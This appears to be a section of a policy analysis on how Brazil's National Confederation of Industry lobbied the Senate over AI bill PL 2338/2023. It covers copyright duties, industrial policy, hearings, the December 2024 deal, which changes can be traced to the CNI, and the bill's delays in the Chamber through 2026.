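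Authors and publishers hold that copying a work to train a commercial model requires permission, like any other use. In April 2024 Pro-Música Brasil (2024), which represents record companies, joined organisations from film, publishing, theatre and journalism in asking for prior consent, control over the use of works, and payment. They objected that technology giants were absorbing Brazil's culture without giving anything back to its creators or the country. Pro-Música Brasil's president, Paulo Rosa, said in *Mercado fonográfico defende a criatividade humana* (2024) that creators welcome AI that helps human artists but reject tools that replace them. Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede told Brasil de Fato that many digital artists were already losing work to AI.

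Neither Pastl Pontes nor the business associations estimated what the duties would cost, and the bill does not set a price, so the claim that the duties would make national AI unviable is unproven. The claim is most persuasive for a small Brazilian developer, which would have to trace and pay thousands of copyright owners, while those owners might find it harder to pursue a foreign competitor that trained its model abroad. But the bill is not yet law, so it cannot have caused Brazil's dependence on foreign systems, which Jefferson Gomes had acknowledged in the Senate.

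The CNI's 2026 Agenda proposes a more specific alternative. Developers would have access to works for training unless the owner restricts it, and private organisations would build databases of authorised works and pay the owners collectively. This is closer to the Senate text than the CNI's earlier warning suggests, since both allow an owner to refuse. They differ mainly on whether owners who don't object are paid. Under the Senate text, a novelist who hasn't objected is entitled to payment when a company trains a commercial model on her books, whereas under the CNI's plan she would probably be paid only if they were in one of the databases.

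The Senate kept the copyright chapter. Senator Marcos Rogério had tried to remove it through Amendment 151, arguing that copyright was too complex for a general AI law, as Gomes reported. Creators got a right to refuse, which is weaker than the prior consent they had requested. CGI.br defends the result as a necessary base to which Congress or regulators can add detail later.

### Industrial policy

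Nova Indústria Brasil (NIB), the industrial policy that the federal government launched in January 2024, combines credit, subsidies and public purchasing. Its six missions include health production and the digital transformation of industry. *Perspectivas de construção e efetivação do Plano Nova Indústria Brasil* (Cunha, 2024), written for the CNI, describes the policy's main instruments. They include up to R$405.7 billion in finance for 2023–2026 and two programmes that matter for AI. MOVER offers carmakers R$19.3 billion in credits for innovation and cleaner vehicles between 2024 and 2028. Brasil Mais Produtivo (B+P) aims to raise productivity in up to 200,000 companies. Its R$2 billion pays for advice from SENAI, which the CNI runs, and from the small-business service Sebrae.

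In his slides, Pastl Pontes lists conflict with B+P, MOVER and the NIB among the consequences of the AI bill, but does not explain how it would arise. Presumably the CNI means that the state would subsidise new technology while making it more expensive. This is plausible for MOVER, because self-driving vehicles on public roads can be high-risk. It is less convincing for B+P, because a small factory that uses AI to cut waste or predict a breakdown would normally have a low-risk system, with few duties under the Senate text.

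The CNI's work on the NIB did not treat the AI bill as a threat. In April 2024, Cunha's *Construção e efetivação do plano Nova Indústria do Governo Federal* (2024) listed eleven priority proposals in Congress that could help the policy, from tax relief on machinery to hydrogen rules, and the AI bill was not one of them. In October, less than two months before the Senate vote, Cunha warned that high business costs could undermine the NIB but again did not mention the bill. These omissions suggest that the CNI's industrial policy staff did not then see the bill as a leading problem for the NIB, though the two could still conflict.

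Others have been more specific about the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), the federal programme of AI investment for 2024–2028. Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio told the September hearing that the plan and the bill seemed to come from different countries, because the plan promotes AI in health care while the bill treats much of it as high-risk. But governments routinely pay for new medicines and require proof that they are safe, so the two policies can coexist if the checks are proportionate. Brasscom identified a stronger contradiction, which is that the PBIA is meant to get companies to train models in Brazil on Brazilian culture, while the bill's copyright duties would make that more expensive.

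#### Incentives

The CNI wants the law to promote AI as well as restrict it. Pastl Pontes asks for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. He also asks for research centres, training programmes, preference for systems developed in Brazil, and incentives for start-ups, universities and smaller companies. Aires wanted the AI law to draw on the existing Innovation Law and set lighter rules for the companies and institutions that it supports. She mentioned projects in which students solve problems for industry, partly to keep skilled people in the country. Asked about AI replacing workers, she said professional training was their best protection.

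On paper, the Senate text meets many of these requests. CGI.br points to three articles:

- **Article 7** lets sector authorities set special deadlines and simpler procedures for explaining decisions, according to a company's size.
- **Article 67** requires different criteria for small companies and start-ups that help to develop Brazil's technology industry.
- **Article 73** tells the SIA to create simplified regimes for cases such as industrial research that promotes technological autonomy, and projects in the public interest.

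The text also encourages public bodies to buy Brazilian AI and provides for test environments, or sandboxes, open to companies of different sizes. Senator Pontes said in July 2024 that Gomes's draft was already better on incentives than his own Amendment 1, according to Senado Federal. At the September hearing, Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy organisation, still thought companies had too little reason to join a sandbox. One deterrent is that participants remain liable for any harm their experiments cause to others.

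The value of the simplified regimes depends on rules that regulators have yet to write. A start-up cannot tell from article 67 which documents it may leave out, and a manufacturer cannot be sure that its research will qualify under article 73. The CNI wanted relief that companies could count on when deciding whether to invest.

A firmer commitment might resemble the preference margins that Cunha described for public purchasing. These let a public buyer choose a national product that costs up to 10% more than a foreign one, or up to 20% more if it results from Brazilian research. A public hospital could therefore pay R$1.2 million for locally developed diagnostic software instead of R$1 million for an import. By October 2024 the government had set such margins for construction machinery, solar equipment, buses and rail systems, but not for AI.

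## How did the CNI press its case in Congress, and did the bill change?

The CNI did its best-documented lobbying between July and December 2024, while the Senate committee was rewriting the bill. Much of what it asked for ended up in the text. But other groups wanted many of the same changes, and only a few sources link a particular change to the CNI.

### Before July 2024

On 1 November 2023 the CTIA held a hearing on AI in industry, farming, finance, government and the courts, but none of the eight speakers Senator Gomes introduced came from the CNI, according to Senado Federal's *14ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). Bruno Jorge Soares of the ABDI, the federal agency for industrial development, spoke about manufacturing. He estimated that only 2% of Brazilian industrial companies had reached the most advanced stage of digital automation,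 and said an AI law should therefore support the technology as well as regulate it. The CNI's witnesses made the same argument the following year.

Neither Jefferson Gomes nor Christina Aires mentioned PL 21/2020 in their speeches to the Senate. The CNI may well have preferred it to the jurists' draft, since it was a short bill of general principles, which is close to what Aires requested. Aires said that the CNI had defended the freedom to develop technology in all its submissions and had raised it with senators directly, so its campaign went beyond the public hearings.

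Other business groups openly asked for more time. ABES (2023), the association of Brazilian software companies, urged the committee in November 2023 to extend its work, arguing that Brazil was in a race to innovate, not to regulate. On 3 May 2024, 24 organisations from more than ten sectors called for caution and debate in Fórum Empresarial's *Contribuição acerca do Texto Preliminar da CTIA* (2024), a letter to the committee's leaders. The letter gives a coalition's position, so it is weak evidence of what the CNI itself wanted.

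### The July hearing and the white paper

Senator Gomes presented his report on 18 June 2024. According to Senado Federal, Carlos Viana, who chaired the CTIA, wanted a vote before the July recess. Senator Pontes asked for five more hearings first. Viana persuaded him to accept three, and the committee held them on 1, 2 and 3 July.

Pontes chaired the first, on how to classify risk, and announced seven speakers. Six represented companies or business associations: the CNI, ABES, the AI association Abria, the internet companies' association Conselho Digital, Movimento Brasil Competitivo, and Costa-Ribeiro's startup. The seventh was the lawyer Patricia Peck, who sits on the national cybersecurity committee. Pontes mentioned complaints that he invited only big companies, and cited Costa-Ribeiro as a counterexample. Including a startup founder did broaden the panel, but none of the seven represented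 workers or consumers.

The committee heard from a wider range of people over the whole process. In its *Nota Legislativa relacionada ao PL 2338/2023*, the São Paulo state engineers' union (SEESP) called the process broadly participatory and counted 12 public hearings, whose witnesses included trade unions and civil society groups.

The chairman, Pontes, was sympathetic to the CNI's witness, Jefferson Gomes. Gomes told Pontes that he coordinates a research network on AI in manufacturing, one of the centres Pontes had created as science minister. Pontes praised his speech and did not question the claim that Brazil's bill was by far the most restrictive in the world.

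At the end of the speech, Jefferson Gomes said that 650 business leaders at the latest meeting of the Mobilização Empresarial pela Inovação (MEI), the CNI's innovation forum, had written a white paper with the CNI about the bill's restrictions. He did not list the paper's demands or say who had signed it. Presumably a smaller group wrote it and the meeting gave its support, since 650 people are unlikely to have drafted a text together. Earlier in the hearing, Rodrigo Scotti had said that Abria brings together more than 650 companies. The matching number may be a coincidence, but Gomes's figure is weak evidence of how many industrialists had studied the bill.

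### Two missed votes

When the committee met again on 4 July, senators had filed 129 amendments and Senator Gomes said he had received almost 2,500 pages of suggestions, according to Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He accepted amendments that protected trade and industrial secrets and recognised international technical standards. He partly accepted amendments that made the probability and severity of harm criteria for deciding what is high-risk. But he rejected those that would have changed the law's scope, which was the CNI's main concern.

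That morning, Senator Gomes said he had met many requests and singled out the CNI's point about development as an example. He added that an agreement was necessary because Brazil was turning its industries into assemblers of foreign parts. It is unclear whether he thought he had already satisfied the CNI or still needed to. Earlier in the speech, he had complained about people who settle a point and immediately reopen the bargaining. After mentioning the CNI, he said that if the committee could not move ahead on what it had agreed, the process was no longer negotiation but delay or boycott. He did not say whom he meant in either case.

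Viana scheduled the vote for 9 July, but near the start of that day's meeting he announced that there would be no vote (Senado Federal, *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). Senator Izalci Lucas, who led the congressional caucus for science and technology, congratulated him and cited a report by the CNI. Izalci said the CNI was right about the bill's effects on innovation. He also said he had just filed new amendments and asked the committee to wait until after the recess. Much like the CNI, he objected in particular that article 1 regulated the technology itself and not its uses.

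Viana's answer is the most direct statement by a senator about the CNI's success. He said that the confederation Izalci had cited, which he did not name, had presented ten points and that the committee had met nine. He complained that the tenth had then become a controversy. He did not list the points. His count is hard to reconcile with Aires's testimony eight weeks later, when she was still asking for a narrower scope, exhaustive lists, fewer assessments and no overlap between regulators. Either those requests were not among the ten, or Viana counted some requests as met when the CNI had not received all it asked for. His remark shows that the committee had a list of the CNI's demands and was tracking how many it had met.

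The CNI helped the senators who wanted to delay the vote, but Viana gave other reasons for a delay. He said that critics were spreading disinformation about censorship on social networks, that senators needed time to understand the text, and that a very controversial bill would fail on the Senate floor or in the Chamber. Izalci noted that the argument had drifted to fake news, which was not his concern. Viana also expected senators to spend the following months on October's municipal elections, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). He was a prospective candidate for mayor of Belo Horizonte. That same morning, Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president and the bill's author, had called for a vote before the recess.

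### What the CNI did with the extra time

Aires told the committee on 4 September that the CNI welcomed the pause and was using it to hold a round of technical meetings with all branches of industry. She said public universities that develop AI had also asked to be heard. The minutes, published by the Federal Senate, list her as representing the CNI's president, Ricardo Alban.

Senator Pontes had requested this hearing too. The other four speakers were Prado, Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio, Matthew Reisman, and Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American association of technology companies. All five wanted changes to the bill. Lang offered to send Pontes detailed proposals and said her team would be in Brazil the following week. Again, the panel included no union, consumer association or digital rights group.

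Lemos, who wanted a different bill, complained that the Senate had published the responses to its public consultation only after people filed freedom of information requests. Secrecy is at least as much of a problem for those who suspect industry of weakening the bill, because without the submissions, outsiders can't easily compare what each lobby requested with what the rapporteur changed. For the CNI, that comparison would need the ten points Viana mentioned and the MEI white paper.

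### The November text and the December deal

The final negotiations began after the elections and brought in more of the federal government. In an opinion article for Brasil de Fato, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins of Diracom, a group that campaigns for the right to communication, wrote that the government had discreetly supported the bill until then but began to favour a weaker text in late November. They linked the shift to the arrival of the economic ministries and the ministry of industry, which they said were "possibly" following the agenda of business groups. They offer no document or named official to support the link to business groups.

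Valente and Martins also made the strongest accusation against the CNI, blaming the failure of the earlier committee vote on lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, together with resistance from the right and far right. They added that the CNI wanted to remove protections for workers. A more cautious news report by Brasil de Fato in early December listed the CNI, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents. That description is too simple for the CNI, which had asked the Senate to rewrite the bill, not to drop it.

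Senator Gomes read out a new text on 28 November. It added simplified rules for industrial research and for projects that serve industrial policy. It also cut most of article 58, on the protection of workers. The cuts included measures against mass dismissals and a guarantee of human review for automated decisions that affect employees. Valente and Martins had reported pressure to close the high-risk list, but it stayed open.

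Valente and Martins listed workers' organisations among the groups calling for a law with strong rights. The change to article 58 was a serious loss for these organisations, because most of the provisions aimed at employees facing mass automation had gone. The factory's recruitment software would remain high-risk, so a rejected applicant could still ask for human review.

Business representatives presented their demands as a defence of jobs. Aires had argued in September that social rights cost public money, and that a law which stifles innovation also reduces the taxes that pay for them. Her argument depends on the bill stifling innovation, which the CNI asserted but did not measure. It also includes no reason why companies would innovate less if they had to have a person review an automated dismissal. Viana responded to talk of lobbying by saying that the committee had heard every sector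 and that senators alone would decide.

The committee planned to vote on 3 December. That afternoon Brasscom and its allies published their letter against the copyright chapter, without the CNI's signature. The committee voted two days later, with both Izalci and Laércio Oliveira present, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). It approved the text by a symbolic vote after a deal among the party blocs, as Brasil de Fato reported, and sent it to the floor under an urgent procedure.

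The full terms of the deal are not public. One concession, the removal of large-scale content recommendation from the approved list of high-risk uses, probably mattered a great deal to the right. Senator Gomes had only narrowed that item in July. It concerned social networks, so removing it did little for manufacturers. The dispute also divided former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, to which Gomes, Pontes, Izalci and Marcos Rogério all belonged, and the rapporteur needed his own colleagues' support.

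Some senators were still unhappy with the bill on 10 December. Party leaders requested a special debate, and the Liberal Party asked for a separate vote on one amendment, according to Senado Federal. The Senate passed the bill the same day.

### Which changes can be traced to the CNI?

The table lists five changes between the mid-2024 drafts and the Senate text. For each change, it shows who wanted it and, separately, any evidence that the CNI brought it about.

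| Change | Who wanted it | Evidence of the CNI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Development exempt before release | CNI, Prado | Izalci cited a CNI report when he criticised article 1 |
| Preliminary assessment optional | Prado and Costa-Ribeiro wanted it loosened; the CNI wanted it only for doubtful cases | None beyond the CNI's own request |
| Simplified rules for industrial research | CNI | The wording comes from a law that Aires had cited |
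| More power for sector regulators | CNI, Pontes, Senator Rogério Carvalho | None beyond the CNI's own request |
| Fewer protections for workers | CNI, according to Valente and Martins | Their accusation, without documents |

The exemption for development is the CNI's most valuable gain. The timing fits its campaign. Senator Gomes refused to change the law's scope on 4 July, Aires was still complaining about it on 4 September, and the December text contained the exemption. But Prado made almost the same request at the September hearing, and both pointed to the EU's AI Act, which already had such a rule. The rapporteur could have copied the rule from there without the CNI's influence.

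There is clearer evidence that the CNI may have influenced the simplified rules. One clause that Valente and Martins quote from the November text covers innovation and research in the "productive environment", aimed at technological capacity and autonomy. It matches the opening article of Brazil's 2004 Innovation Law almost word for word. Aires had asked the Senate in September to draw on that law, and none of the other four speakers had mentioned it. Still, the clause could have come from elsewhere. Izalci told the committee that he had worked on putting innovation into the Constitution, and any ministry that deals with research would know the Innovation Law well.

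The CNI's position on sector regulators already had support in the Senate. At the July meeting, Rogério Carvalho, a senator from the governing Workers' Party, praised the idea of sharing powers among several agencies. Senator Pontes also wanted sector rules. Because the change had support from both left and right, it might have happened even without the CNI.

By contrast, Valente and Martins name the CNI as a group that wanted the cut in article 58, but Aires did not ask for it in her public testimony. She discussed workers only when members of the public asked about them, and then she recommended training. The CNI could have made the request in private, and an employers' body has an obvious interest in fewer rules on dismissals. The accusation is plausible, but the available evidence does not prove it.

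Izalci had filed six amendments (numbers 104 to 109) before the meeting of 4 July. Senator Gomes accepted one, on international standards, and parts of three others, on risk, certification and the SIA. He rejected the other two, on the high-risk list and copyright. Izalci did not say that the CNI had written any of the amendments, so they are another, imperfect test of its influence. If they did reflect its views, the outcome would suggest that the CNI's allies could win technical improvements in July but not changes to the bill's basic design. The larger concessions came only in the final negotiations, when the rapporteur needed votes.

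### In the Chamber

The CNI kept AI on its short list of priorities after the Senate vote. Its 2025 minimum agenda included AI alongside tax reform, energy and exports, according to Congresso em Foco's *Setor industrial apresenta prioridades ao Congresso na agenda de 2025*. The same article credits the Legislative Agenda with contributing to the 2017 labour reform and the 2020 sanitation law. The book covers dozens of bills a year, so such credit is easy to claim, but it helps explain why members take part in choosing the priorities.

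Rodrigo Pastl Pontes presented the CNI's case to the Chamber's special commission in August 2025. In his slides, he gave the Senate little credit and first criticized the regulation of AI from its conception, which the Senate had largely dropped from the bill.

The 2026 Legislative Agenda is more positive in tone than the slides. It credits the Senate with improving the original text and makes more specific requests on penalties and copyright.

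The CNI has not explained the change of tone. The audience may be part of the reason, since slides for a committee that is about to rewrite a bill tend to focus on its faults. By 2026 the CNI also had the Senate's concessions to protect. The Chamber can remove these as well as add new ones, and digital rights groups were asking it to make the preliminary assessment compulsory again. If the CNI dismissed the whole Senate text, it would find it harder to defend the parts it liked.

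The Chamber then ran out of time to vote on the bill before the elections. Its president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote on 9 June 2026 and made it conditional on an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). After the vote was postponed again in July, Startupi described companies as stuck in a regulatory vacuum while they adapted to strict new demands from the electoral court.

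While the bill is delayed, the CNI's members have no new duties under it, but they also lack the legal certainty that the confederation's witnesses asked for. Motta's condition makes further changes harder to win, because the CNI has to persuade senators as well as deputies before the vote. The senators have already refused to delete the copyright chapter or close the high-risk list.
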